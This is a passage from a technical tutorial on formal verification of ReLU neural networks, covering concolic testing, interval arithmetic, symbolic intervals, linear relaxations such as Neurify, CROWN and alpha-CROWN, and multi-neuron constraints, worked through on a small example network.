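DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, runs a real image through the network and records the resulting activation pattern. It treats one pixel as a symbolic variable, keeps the others fixed, and uses a solver to look for a value of that pixel that changes the label but not the activation pattern. They tested DeepCheck on ten images of digits and a small network with 92% accuracy. The solver found such a value for 126 of the 7,840 pixels, with at least one in every image.

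For the other 7,714 pixels, the solver showed only that changing any one of them cannot alter the label while the activation pattern stays the same. A larger change to one of these pixels may switch a neuron on or off. The search did not cover those cases, so it did not prove these pixels safe.

Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", explores a program one path at a time. The tool runs the program on an actual input and records the conditions along its path. It then reverses one condition, keeps the ones before it, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the new list. The program follows a different path on that input, and the process repeats.

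On the small network, a run might start at (5, 4), where f is 21 and both neurons are on. Reversing the condition on h2 gives x + y ≤ 8, and the solver might return (4, 1), where f is 11. Reversing the condition on h1 gives 2x + 3y ≤ 0, which has no solution in the box. These two tests cover every feasible path, but they do not prove f ≤ 25. If the limit were 23, both tests would still pass, even though f exceeds 23 at (6, 5). A proof also needs the solver to show, for each path, that no input on it breaks the limit.

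Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, presented the first concolic tester for neural networks. They considered it intractable to cover all activation patterns in a network of practical size, so they aimed for weaker coverage goals. One such goal is neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test has turned on. This goal is very weak. In the small network, the single test at (5, 4) achieves full neuron coverage without following path B. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes neuron-level coverage as a rather shallow picture of what a network does.

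Concolic testing works well for finding failures in networks far too large to explore exhaustively. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to five image classifiers, the largest with 15 million parameters, using 100 images for each. With 15 minutes per image and at most one pixel altered, the tool changed the predicted label in 300 of the 500 cases, while a search that used only the network's outputs did so in 75. The tool checks every input it finds by running it on the original network, so the failures it reports are real.

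In 11 of the 200 cases where the method produced no label change, the simpler search found a one-pixel change that worked, so at least those 11 network-and-image pairs were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues state that their method is not a verifier.

The same tools can produce a proof if they run to the end. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, searched for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as age, and get different decisions. To test whether their tool could prove that no such pair exists, they zeroed every weight leading from the age input in five networks, which made all five fair by construction. The tool proved it for two of them, one with two seconds left of its 30-minute limit, and ran out of time on the other three, which they rightly report as inconclusive.

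### One pair of expressions per neuron

Like symbolic execution, ReluVal carries expressions in terms of the inputs through the network, but it does not branch at each ReLU. For every neuron, it keeps one pair of linear expressions, a lower and an upper bound, that must hold over the entire input box. A network with 300 neurons needs 300 pairs, however many activation patterns it has, and ReluVal needs no constraint solver.

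A single pair of bounds loses exactness because it has to be valid on both paths, whereas symbolic execution can use x + y − 8 for h2 on path A and 0 on path B. Wang and colleagues prove that the output range computed from such bounds always contains the true one, but unstable neurons can make it wider, and the analysis may then return "unknown" for a true property such as f ≤ 25.

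## Bounding outputs with intervals and symbolic expressions

ReluVal's pairs of expressions refine interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron by a pair of numbers. Ramon Moore set out interval arithmetic in a 1966 book. It is fast, and its bounds contain every possible output, but they are often far too wide. Symbolic expressions remove some of the excess width, and for some networks all of it.

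### Arithmetic on intervals

An interval [a, b] stands for every number from a to b. The rules for calculating with intervals give the smallest and largest results that the operands allow:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

w × [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0

w × [a, b] = [wb, wa] if w < 0

ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. If v lies in [0, 3], for example, then −2v lies in [−6, 0], and its smallest value comes from the largest v. The rule for ReLU works because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest output comes from its smallest input.

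Liu and colleagues combine these rules into one for a whole neuron. To get the lower bound of the weighted sum, the rule multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound of its input, then adds the products and the bias. To get the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds.

In the small network, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], so the calculation runs as follows:

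2x + 3y lies in [8, 12] + [3, 15] = [11, 27], so h1 lies in [11, 27].

x + y − 8 lies in [4, 6] + [1, 5] − 8 = [−3, 3], so h2 lies in [0, 3].

f = h1 − h2 lies in [11, 27] − [0, 3] = [8, 27].

Symbolic execution gave the exact range of f as [11, 24]. The interval bound is wider than this range at both ends and includes values above 25, so it does not prove f ≤ 25.

The calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network on one input, since it uses each weight once for the lower bound and once for the upper. The idea has stayed in use because it takes so little computation. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output, describes passing bounds from layer to layer as a key ingredient of the best current verifiers. Plain intervals are one of the simplest ways to pass those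 bounds.

### Why the interval contains every output

An interval of this kind is useful for a proof only if no input in the box can produce an output outside it. Wang and colleagues prove this with a property called inclusion isotonicity, which means that a smaller input box always gives a result inside the result for the larger box. Write F(X) for the interval that the rules produce from an input box X. Then F is inclusion isotonic if

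X′ ⊆ X implies F(X′) ⊆ F(X).

Each rule has this property. Suppose [a′, b′] lies inside [a, b], so that a ≤ a′ and b′ ≤ b. Multiplying by a positive weight preserves both inequalities. Multiplying by a negative weight reverses them, and the rule swaps the ends to match. Adding two intervals adds their inequalities. For ReLU, a ≤ a′ gives max(0, a) ≤ max(0, a′), and the same holds for the upper ends. A network is a sequence of these steps, so it has the property too.

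The proof also uses the fact that interval arithmetic on a single point is ordinary arithmetic. If a box contains only the point p, the two ends of every interval coincide and F gives exactly f(p). For any point p in X, the box containing only p lies inside X, so f(p) lies inside F(X) by inclusion isotonicity. Therefore F(X) contains every output that the network can produce from X.

Both facts hold in the small network. At the point (5, 4), the rules give [21, 21], which is inside [8, 27]. If x is limited to [4, 5] instead of [4, 6], they give [9, 25], which is also inside [8, 27]. This narrowing is why ReluVal splits a box in two when its first attempt at a proof fails.

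The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so ReluVal rounds each bound outward to keep the guarantee valid on a real computer. The proof also doesn't limit how much wider F(X) can be than the true output range.

### The dependency problem

Most of the excess width has a single cause, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a network that computes 2x − x. Its output is simply x, so for x in [0, 1] the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and then subtracts:

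[0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

The resulting interval is three times as wide as it should be. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval subtraction allows this because of the dependency problem: it uses only the two terms' intervals, not the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

The rules give the exact range of each first-layer neuron, because its weighted sum uses each input once and the inputs in a box vary independently. The problem arises from the second layer on, where the values being combined all depend on the same few inputs.

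In ReluVal's own illustration, where h2 is ReLU(x + y) without the −8, h1 lies in [11, 27] and h2 in [5, 11], both exact, and interval arithmetic bounds the output by

[11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22].

The limit there is 20, so the bound of 22 is too high to prove the property. The output could reach 22 only if h1 were 27 and h2 were 5 for the same input. But h1 is 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and h2 is 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

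Each later layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, and Liu and colleagues note that the error builds up quickly with depth. The error can grow even while the true values shrink. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a two-variable system that contracts at every step but whose interval bounds grow without limit.

### Carrying expressions instead of numbers

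ReluVal simplifies expressions before putting in numbers, much as a person would simplify 2x − x to x. The lower expression in a neuron's pair, L, and the upper one, U, together form the neuron's symbolic interval.

In the first layer, the weighted sum is already a linear expression in the inputs, so L and U are both equal to it. In later layers, ReluVal combines the expressions from the layer before according to the sign of each weight, just as interval arithmetic combines numbers:

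- The new L is the sum of each positive weight times its input's L and each negative weight times its input's U, plus the bias.
- The new U is the sum of each positive weight times its input's U and each negative weight times its input's L, plus the bias.

Terms in the same input then add up or cancel. In ReluVal's example, where both ReLUs are always on, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y.

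The last step is concretization, which replaces a linear expression with a number that bounds it over the box. The expression is largest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its upper end and every input with a negative coefficient is at its lower end. It is smallest when these are reversed. An equivalent method starts from the middle of the box. At (5, 3), the expression x + 2y equals 11. From there x can move by 1 and y by 2, which changes the expression by at most 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The output therefore lies in [6, 16], which is its exact range and proves that it stays within the limit of 20.

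For a property such as φ5, the same cancellation makes it worthwhile to bound the difference between two scores instead of each score separately.

### What happens at a ReLU

At each ReLU, ReluVal has to turn a pair of expressions for the weighted sum into a pair for the output. Wang and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1 in their paper, and it distinguishes three cases:

- **Always off.** If the maximum of U over the box is 0 or less, the weighted sum is never positive. The output is 0, so both expressions become 0.
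- **Always on.** If the minimum of L over the box is 0 or more, the weighted sum is never negative. The ReLU changes nothing, so both expressions stay as they are.
- **Unstable.** In all other cases, L becomes 0. U stays as it is if its own minimum over the box is 0 or more, and otherwise becomes a constant, its maximum over the box.

The new lower expression for an unstable neuron is 0, which is valid because a ReLU's output is never negative. The output is the larger of 0 and the weighted sum, and U is at least the weighted sum everywhere, so U is a valid upper bound wherever it is not negative. If U is negative somewhere in the box, it is below the true output there, and a constant has to replace it.

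The test on U uses its minimum, as Liu and colleagues spell out. This is easy to misread in Wang and colleagues' notation, which marks a minimum with a line under the expression and a maximum with a line over it. Using the maximum instead would make the method unsound. In the small network, the upper expression for h2 is x + y − 8, whose maximum is 3, so the mistaken test would keep it. The lower expression for f would then be (2x + 3y) − (x + y − 8) = x + 2y + 8, which is at least 14 throughout the box. The verifier would certify that f is never below 14, although f is 11 at (4, 1).

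An unstable neuron in the first layer always loses its upper expression, because L and U are identical there and a negative minimum for L is also one for U. An unstable neuron can keep U only from the second layer on.

### The two small networks compared

In the adapted network, h1 is always on and keeps its expression, while h2 is unstable. The lower expression of h2 becomes 0, and its upper expression, which has a minimum of −3, becomes the constant 3. The negative weight on h2 means that its upper bound enters the lower expression for f, and its lower bound enters the upper one:

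L = (2x + 3y) − 3, with a minimum of 8.

U = (2x + 3y) − 0, with a maximum of 27.

The result is [8, 27], exactly what plain intervals gave.

| Network | Plain intervals | Symbolic intervals | True range | Limit | Do the symbolic bounds prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2 = ReLU(x + y) | [0, 22] | [6, 16] | [6, 16] | 20 | Yes |
| h2 = ReLU(x + y − 8) | [8, 27] | [8, 27] | [11, 24] | 25 | No |

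Keeping the expression for h1 made no difference in the second network, because h2 had been reduced to constants, leaving nothing for the x and y in h1 to cancel against. The upper bound of 27 comes from the point (6, 5), where 2x + 3y is 27. At that point h2 is 3 and f is 24, but the upper expression for f treats h2 as 0.

This leaves the property f ≤ 25 undecided. ReluVal then checks whether the middle of the box, (5, 3), is a counterexample. It is not, because f is 19 there, so the search for a proof has to continue with smaller boxes or better bounds.

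Adding a second layer with two neurons shows why keeping an expression helps and what is lost when one is dropped. One neuron computes g = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 10). The other applies ReLU to h1, which leaves it unchanged because h1 is always positive. The new output is h1 − g.

The weighted sum of g has the lower expression 2x + 3y − 13, with a minimum of −2, and the upper expression 2x + 3y − 10, with a minimum of 1. ReluVal therefore treats g as unstable and sets its lower expression to 0, but it keeps the upper one. (In fact g is always on, since h1 − h2 is never below 11, but the computed bounds do not show it.)

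For the lower bound of h1 − g, ReluVal subtracts the upper expression of g, and the inputs cancel:

(2x + 3y) − (2x + 3y − 10) = 10.

For the upper bound, the symbolic analysis subtracts the lower expression of g, which is now 0, so the maximum remains 27. The symbolic result is [10, 27], plain intervals give [−6, 27], and the true range is [10, 13]. The lower bound is exact because the analysis kept the upper expression of g, but replacing the lower expression with 0 left the upper bound at more than twice the true maximum.

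### How much the expressions gain

Wang and colleagues also show that symbolic bounds always contain the true range and are never wider than plain interval bounds:

true range ⊆ symbolic bounds ⊆ plain interval bounds.

The first part follows by induction on the layers. If L and U are valid bounds for every neuron in one layer, the rule for signs gives valid bounds on the weighted sums in the next, and the three ReLU cases keep those bounds valid.

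The second part holds because the minimum of a sum is at least as large as the sum of the separate minimums, since one input may not minimise every term at once. Plain interval analysis adds up the separate minimums, whereas ReluVal adds up the expressions first and then takes the minimum. The same reasoning applies to maximums, with the inequality reversed. At an unstable neuron, both methods use 0 as the lower bound, and ReluVal's upper bound is at most the plain one.

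Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. The gain depends on how many neurons are unstable. Symbolic intervals removed all of the error in one of the two small networks and none in the other. Wider input boxes make more neurons unstable, so the benefit tends to be smallest when the property covers a large region.

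The expressions also take more memory than numbers. Each one has a coefficient for every network input, plus a constant. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a symbolic interval consists of 12 numbers where a plain interval has two. ReluVal's digit classifier has 784 inputs and needs 1,570 numbers for each neuron. Both amounts are easily manageable, but memory use grows with the number of inputs, and the networks in many current applications have far more.

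### Networks that intervals cannot certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that it is not always possible to train a network that interval arithmetic handles well, even for a classifier with one input and three data points. Developers therefore cannot always rely on training to avoid the dependency problem.

The points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the most one can ask is that the output keep the right sign within any radius r below 1 of each point. A network with two ReLUs achieves this:

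f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|.

The output is positive strictly between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, so the network is robust at every radius below 1. Interval arithmetic can prove this only for radii below 0.5. For x in [−r, r], it bounds each ReLU by [0, r] and computes an output range of [1 − 2r, 1], while the true range is [1 − r, 1]. To reach 1 − 2r, x would have to equal r in one ReLU and −r in the other. ReluVal's symbolic intervals give the same result, because both neurons are unstable and ReluVal drops their symbolic expressions.

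Other weights do better. The network

f(x) = 1 − 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 × ReLU(−x − 0.9)

is flat between −0.9 and 0.9 and then falls steeply, reaching 0 at −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic proves the right sign around all three points for every radius below 0.95. A longer flat part and a steeper fall would bring the limit closer to 1.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or depth, allows interval proofs at every radius below 1. Suppose one did. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it would have to be exactly 0 at −1, and for the same reason at 1. As the central step of their proof, they show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two such points, there is an interval strictly between them whose computed range contains that output. So some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 has a computed range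 that includes 0. For some r below 1, [−r, r] contains [a, b]. By inclusion isotonicity, the computed range for [−r, r] also includes 0, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the output is positive there.

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger limit that also applies at smaller radii. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the output must be −1 and 1 in turn. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), there is no such network for which interval analysis can prove that the output has the right sign within radius α of every point. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. They also showed that a network with one hidden layer can always classify such points robustly, so the limit comes from the proof method.

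This happens because the output has to zigzag. Changing the slope from 1 to −1 takes a new ReLU that contributes a slope of −2, and changing it back takes another that contributes 2. Once a ReLU turns on as x increases, it stays on. The contributions still add up to a slope of 1 or −1, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, so its bounds get wider with every turn. Some ReLUs can instead turn on as x decreases, but this only moves part of the error to the opposite end of the line.

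### Approximate and exact bounds

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin δ above 0, there is a network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. This theorem is consistent with the limits above because δ is never 0. In the three-point example, the theorem guarantees a network with interval proofs at radius 0.99, and another at 0.999, but no single network covers every radius below 1.

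The limit on exactness also depends on using real numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, studied networks that use floating-point numbers, the finite set of rounded numbers that computers work with. They proved that for any function rounded to such numbers, some network matches it perfectly on inputs between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic on that network gives the exact smallest and largest output for every box of these inputs. It follows that any robust floating-point classifier has a counterpart that makes the same predictions and whose robustness can be proved with intervals.

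Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while the best provably robust networks stay below 63%. Mirman and colleagues, who cited similar figures in 2021, offered their theorems as an explanation for this gap. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that provably robust networks have no fundamental limit on what they can express.

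The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain such a large gap. It rules out proofs only as the radius approaches half the distance between differently labelled points, and the ten-fold slope above already reaches 95% of that distance with two neurons. The limit for one hidden layer is more serious, but deeper networks can avoid it. However, the existence theorems do not show that a network of reasonable size would be enough, or that training would find it. The gap may therefore have more to do with network size and training than with what is possible in principle.

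Knowing that a network easier to analyse with intervals exists is little help to someone who has to verify the one they already have. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard. They also report that for networks trained in the usual way, interval-style methods can verify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. Developers who want certificates therefore often include the bounds in training, so that the learned weights keep the bounds narrow. Xie and Alanwar note that most such training uses plain intervals.

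*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares plain intervals with more precise methods that enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For some simple piecewise linear functions of one input, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. The more precise methods can give exact bounds for a larger class of these functions. With several inputs, however, even the most precise method that treats one neuron at a time cannot give exact bounds for every piecewise linear function, whichever network computes it.

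## Tighter bounds when a ReLU may be on or off

ReluVal replaces the unstable neuron h2 with the constants 0 and 3, so its bounds on f, [8, 27], are too wide to prove f ≤ 25. Linear relaxation instead encloses h2 between two sloping lines, so the bounds on h2 still vary with the inputs.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Let z be the weighted sum of an unstable neuron, with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive. Over this range the graph of ReLU(z) is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs with slope 1 to (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, the straight line joining its two ends never passes below it. That line is

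u(z − l)/(u − l).

On the lower side, any line az with a between 0 and 1 will do. If z is positive, az is at most z, and if z is negative, az is at most 0. Together, for every z in [l, u]:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The region between the lines contains points that no ReLU produces. With l = −3 and u = 3, it allows an output of 1.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The relaxation is still sound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the rule that a relaxation may add false activations as long as it never excludes a true one.

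### Neurify's parallel lines

Neurify sets a = u/(u − l), which is also the slope of the upper line, so its two lines are parallel. For h2 the slope is 3/6 = 0.5:

0.5(x + y − 8) ≤ h2 ≤ 0.5(x + y − 8) + 1.5.

Since f = h1 − h2, the upper line for h2 goes into the lower expression for f, and the lower line goes into the upper expression:

L = (2x + 3y) − 0.5(x + y − 8) − 1.5 = 1.5x + 2.5y + 2.5, with a minimum of 11.

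U = (2x + 3y) − 0.5(x + y − 8) = 1.5x + 2.5y + 4, with a maximum of 25.5.

The lower bound is now exact. ReluVal's lower bound of 8 combined the smallest h1, at (4, 1), with the largest h2, at (6, 5). Neurify's upper line for h2 is 0 at (4, 1), which rules out this impossible combination. The upper bound has dropped from 27 to 25.5, which is still too high to prove f ≤ 25.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, and the lower line is furthest from it at the two ends. Wang and colleagues show that the largest distance is the same in each case:

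−ul/(u − l).

For h2 this is 1.5, whereas concretization can be wrong by as much as u, which is 3. The error depends on both the width of the range and where zero falls in it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose weighted sum lies in [−2, 18] with one whose sum lies in [−4, 4]. The formula gives a maximum error of 1.8 for the wide range and 2 for the narrow one.

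Wang and colleagues call their relaxation the tightest achievable, meaning that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error. To prove this for the lower line, suppose a line stays within m of the ReLU at both ends, so that it is at least −m at z = l and at least u − m at z = u. Its height at z = 0 is then at least −ul/(u − l) − m. A valid lower line cannot be above 0 there, so m must be at least −ul/(u − l).

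From the second layer on, a neuron's weighted sum has separate lower and upper expressions. Neurify computes the range of each over the input box and relaxes each with its own l and u, which gives smaller errors than using one wide range for both. On three digit classifiers, the output ranges were about half as wide as those from plain intervals. Wang and colleagues report that the relaxation removed on average 59.64% more of the error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did.

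The relaxation also tightens the bound in an example from the previous section. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−r, r], ReluVal could show only that f is at least 1 − 2r. The upper lines for the two neurons are 0.5(x + r) and 0.5(−x + r). The x terms cancel in their sum, leaving r, so the lower bound on f is 1 − r, which is exact.

### Choosing the slope

Neurify's slope has the smallest maximum error at the neuron, but it does not always give the best bound on the output. With a general slope a, the upper expression for f is

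(2x + 3y) − a(x + y − 8),

and its maximum over the box, at (6, 5), is 27 − 3a.

| Slope a | Upper expression for f | Maximum | Proves f ≤ 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x + 3y | 27 | No |
| 0.5 (Neurify) | 1.5x + 2.5y + 4 | 25.5 | No |
| 1 | x + 2y + 8 | 24 | Yes |

With a = 1, the bound is exact and the verifier proves the property without splitting the problem. The lower line is then z itself, which is 3 below the ReLU at z = −3. This error does not loosen the bound, because f reaches its maximum at (6, 5), where z = 3 and the line touches the ReLU.

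For a different output, the same slope can be the worst choice. If the network computed h1 + h2 and the property were a lower limit on that sum, the relaxation would give a lower bound of 11 − 3a. The exact minimum is 11, so a = 0 would be best.

DeepPoly and CROWN, two verifiers from the same period, pick the slope by a rule. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

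(1 − a)u²/2 + al²/2.

A neuron therefore gets the line z if it is positive over most of its range, and the line 0 if it is negative over most of it. For h2, u and |l| are both 3, so the area is 4.5 whatever the slope. CROWN's rule picks a = 1 when there is a tie, which proves f ≤ 25. A rule that picked a = 0 would prove only f ≤ 27.

The rule does help in larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same parallel lines as Neurify. On two large classifiers, one for digits and one for photographs, CROWN certified input changes that were on average 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

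CROWN and DeepPoly also handle activation functions with no straight pieces, such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh. They need only two lines that enclose the curve over [l, u]. If the curve bends in only one direction there, the line joining its endpoints bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other.

### Substituting backwards from the output

Whereas ReluVal and Neurify carry expressions forward, CROWN and DeepPoly start from the output and work back. To find an upper bound, they proceed as follows:

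1. Write the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Always-on neurons become their weighted sums, and always-off neurons become 0.
3. Write each weighted sum in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms in each neuron.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then concretize.

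A lower bound takes the same steps with the two lines exchanged. On the small network both directions give the same result, because there is only one hidden layer. The difference appears when an unstable neuron reaches the output along more than one route. Suppose a second layer computes

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k2 = ReLU(h2 + 5),

and the output is k1 − k2. Both new neurons are always on, so the output is (h1 + h2) − (h2 + 5) = h1 − 5, which lies in [6, 22].

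When the method works backwards, h2 cancels in step 3, before the method has to relax it, and the bounds are exact. When it works forwards, it has already replaced h2 with its two lines by the time it reaches the second layer. The upper bound on k1 − k2 then uses the upper line for the h2 in k1 and the lower line for the h2 in k2. With Neurify's slope the lines are 1.5 apart, so the result is [4.5, 23.5]. This is the dependency problem again, with h2 in place of an input. Boetius and colleagues state that, in general, backward propagation of linear bounds adds no error on the purely linear parts of a network.

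Working backwards also lets the method compute each neuron's total coefficient in the output before choosing a line, and use a different slope for each output.

The extra computation comes from finding l and u, the bounds on a neuron's weighted sum that its relaxation needs. CROWN finds them by treating the sum as an output and substituting all the way back to the inputs, and it repeats this for each layer in turn. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as proportional to m²n³, so doubling the depth makes it take about four times as long and doubling the width about eight times. Carrying expressions forward takes on the order of mn² multiplications per network input, which is much less for an ACAS Xu network, with its five inputs. This advantage shrinks for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. CROWN still took only about a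 minute on one processor core to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### Optimising the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can try many and keep the best. A network with thousands of unstable neurons has too many combinations for trial and error, but the bound changes smoothly enough with the slopes for gradient methods to work. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach, now called α-CROWN after the paper's symbol for the slope.

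α-CROWN computes the bound by backward substitution, works out how the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope a little in the direction that tightens it. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the method resets it to the nearer end. In the small network the upper bound is 27 − 3a, so it falls by 3 for each unit increase in a. Starting from a = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the first step raises a to 0.8 and lowers the bound to 24.6, which already proves the property. The second step would take a to 1.1, so the method sets it to 1, and the bound reaches 24. (The formula printed in the paper has the minimum and maximum over the slopes the wrong way round, and would select the worst slopes.)

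The main alternative is linear programming. A linear programming solver can keep three inequalities for each unstable neuron at once, where h is the neuron's output:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. (A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The solver finds the largest output that satisfies all the inequalities. It uses both lower lines, 0 and z, whereas backward substitution uses one line per term. *GEAR* (2026) also describes this difference for more general nonlinear problems. On the small network, the solver gets 24 straight away.

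If l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best possible slopes give exactly the same bound as the solver. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can do better than the solver because it also improves l and u, although its gradient steps may not find the best slopes.

Suppose the small network continued with a neuron that computes ReLU(f − 20). Its weighted sum lies between −9 and 7 − 3a, where a is the slope used for h2. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 lowers the upper end from 5.5 to 4, which shrinks the new neuron's triangle and cuts the maximum error of its upper line from about 3.4 to 2.8. α-CROWN can make this change while it optimises the bound on the final output. A linear programming solver has to treat l and u as constants, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

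In one test by Xu and colleagues, linear programming gave much tighter bounds than α-CROWN at first, but α-CROWN's bounds became tighter after some gradient steps. A new linear program built from α-CROWN's improved l and u was slightly tighter than either. α-CROWN's practical advantage is speed, because backward substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. Xu and colleagues report that their method is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies these bounds to neural controllers, still gives the same reasons for using them.

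### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes cannot remove all the error. Take two inputs s and t, each in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

p = ReLU(s + t) and q = ReLU(s − t).

The largest possible value of p + q is 2. Each weighted sum lies in [−2, 2], so the upper lines are 0.5(s + t) + 1 and 0.5(s − t) + 1. Their sum is s + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. This bound doesn't depend on the slopes of the lower lines, so α-CROWN cannot improve it. Linear programming also returns 3, at s = 1 and t = 0, where the triangles allow p and q to be 1.5 each, although their true values are both 1.

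Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. For any classifier, some inputs remain undecided because an attack fails to break them and a relaxation fails to prove them robust. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly and find the best result any method of this type could achieve. Almost as many inputs remained undecided, whether or not the networks had been trained to resist attack. They concluded that the whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier. α-CROWN belongs to this class because its lines come from the same triangles.

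The barrier is specific to the triangle, which describes a neuron only by its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a stronger relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time but also uses the separate values that make up the sum. For p, this adds the inequalities

p ≤ 1 + s and p ≤ 1 + t.

The inequalities p ≤ 1 + s and p ≤ 1 + t are both valid because s and t lie between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line is the average of these two bounds, so at least one of them is always as tight as the triangle or tighter. At s = 1 and t = −1, for example, the triangle allows p to be as large as 1, while p ≤ 1 + t forces it to be 0, its true value. The corresponding inequalities for q are q ≤ 1 + s and q ≤ 1 − t. Adding p ≤ 1 + t to q ≤ 1 − t gives p + q ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number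 of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to select useful ones as it runs.

### Constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve two or more neurons at once, such as p + q ≤ 2. To find the right-hand side, a verifier can go through the on and off cases of just those neurons:

- With both on, p + q = 2s, which is at most 2.
- With only p on, the sum is s + t, which is at most 2.
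- With only q on, the sum is s − t, which is at most 2.
- With both off, the sum is 0.

The weakest of the four limits is 2, so p + q ≤ 2 always holds.

This takes much more computation as the groups grow. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider inequalities in which each neuron has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. A group of d neurons has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such combinations of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Each one may require checking all 2ᵈ on and off cases.

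Shmuel and Katz therefore relax only two or three neurons jointly and treat the rest one at a time. To choose them, they adapt a score that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since a neuron worth splitting usually has a triangle that causes a large error. In their worked example, the output must not be negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, and joint constraints on two neurons raise it to 0.1, which proves the property. Both bounds are far below the true minimum of 16.1, but any nonnegative lower bound is enough for the proof.

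Their experiments suggest that it helps to compute joint constraints for only selected neurons. With a limit of 235 minutes per query, the verifier Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries using the partial method, compared with 202 using DeepPoly. When it computed joint constraints for nearly all the neurons, it settled only 94, because the constraints took so long to compute.

Cutting planes take a similar approach from integer programming. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. The inequality p + q ≤ 2 is one, since it cuts off the false point where p and q are both 1.5. Bound propagation can use a cut without calling a linear programming solver. It multiplies the cut by a number b ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression it wants to bound. Because 2 − p − q is never negative,

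p + q ≤ (p + q) + b(2 − p − q) = (1 − b)(p + q) + 2b.

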